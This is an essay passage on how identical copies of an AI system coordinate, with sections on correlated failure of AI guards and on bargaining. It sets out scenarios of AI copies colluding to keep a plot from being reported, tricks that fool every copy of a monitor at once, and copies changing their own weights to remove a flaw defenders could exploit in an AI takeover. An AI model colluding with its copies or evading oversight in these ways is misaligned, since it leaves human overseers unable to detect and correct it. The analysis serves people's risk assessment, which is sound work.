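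Under the betrayal formula, a plot among 1,000 AI systems would stay secret about once in 23,000 attempts if each system independently had a 1% chance of reporting it. But copies of one model don't decide independently. If one would keep the secret, the rest may too, and the chance that the plot stays secret could be close to 99%. The similarity that lets agents coordinate over a poor channel also makes them less likely to inform on each other.

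### Copies that fail together

Shared blind spots are a danger for anyone who relies on copies of an AI system, not only for those who use them as monitors. Suppose a trick fools an AI guard 1% of the time. If 1,000 guards fail independently, an attacker who tries it on all of them will fool about ten, and the rest can raise the alarm. If the guards are identical and the trick exploits a flaw in their weights, it may fool either all 1,000 or none. The average number fooled is the same, but the identical guards have a 1% chance of all failing together.

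A state, a plotter or a large firm could reduce this risk by using several different models, but its agents would then lose some of the benefits of being alike, such as sharing weights and easily understanding each other's shorthand. Human armies make a milder version of this trade-off when they train all their soldiers in the same drills but value officers who question a bad plan.

Shared flaws also give people a possible defence against an AI takeover. A method that stops one copy might stop them all, whereas human rebels have to be beaten group by group. But defenders would first need to find such a flaw, and copies that could change their own weights might remove it.

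### Bandwidth or conflict of interest?

The four arguments depend on fast communication to very different degrees. Speed matters most for drones in a single attack, which already share an aim and only need to time their actions. It matters a good deal inside firms. In a coup, obedience matters more than speed. Between states, the main problem is that each fears the other. Faster messages between their armed forces could make this worse by leaving less time to correct a false alarm.

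Conflicts of interest also limit what a powerful group can do after it wins. Plotters who have seized a capital may quarrel over who rules, and two AI systems from rival companies may disagree about what to do with a world they have taken over. Faster communication lets the systems bargain sooner but doesn't ensure that there is a bargain both would accept.

People could use the same technology to bargain better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI to make possible "unprecedented levels of coordination, cooperation, and competent governance", and recommends building tools now for reaching deals and making collective decisions. Two countries negotiating over ten issues with two options each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible treaties, too many for diplomats to discuss one by one. AI negotiators that know each side's priorities could compare all of these treaties and find one that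 both sides prefer to having no treaty. If both governments trusted the software, it could search without revealing either side's priorities to the other.

This helps only where a good deal exists and both sides can rely on it. For the ten fishing fleets, an AI negotiator would be less useful than a system that monitored the catch and reported cheats to someone with the power to fine them. Parliaments and voters would still need time to decide whether they wanted the deal. Plotters could also use the tools to agree in advance who would get which government post.

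How much good the tools do could depend on timing. The Forethought paper argues that an agreement to share power after the arrival of very advanced AI is feasible only if people work on it beforehand. As long as nobody knows which company or country will lead, each has a reason to accept limits on the winner, because it may lose. Once one is clearly ahead, it has much less to gain from signing.
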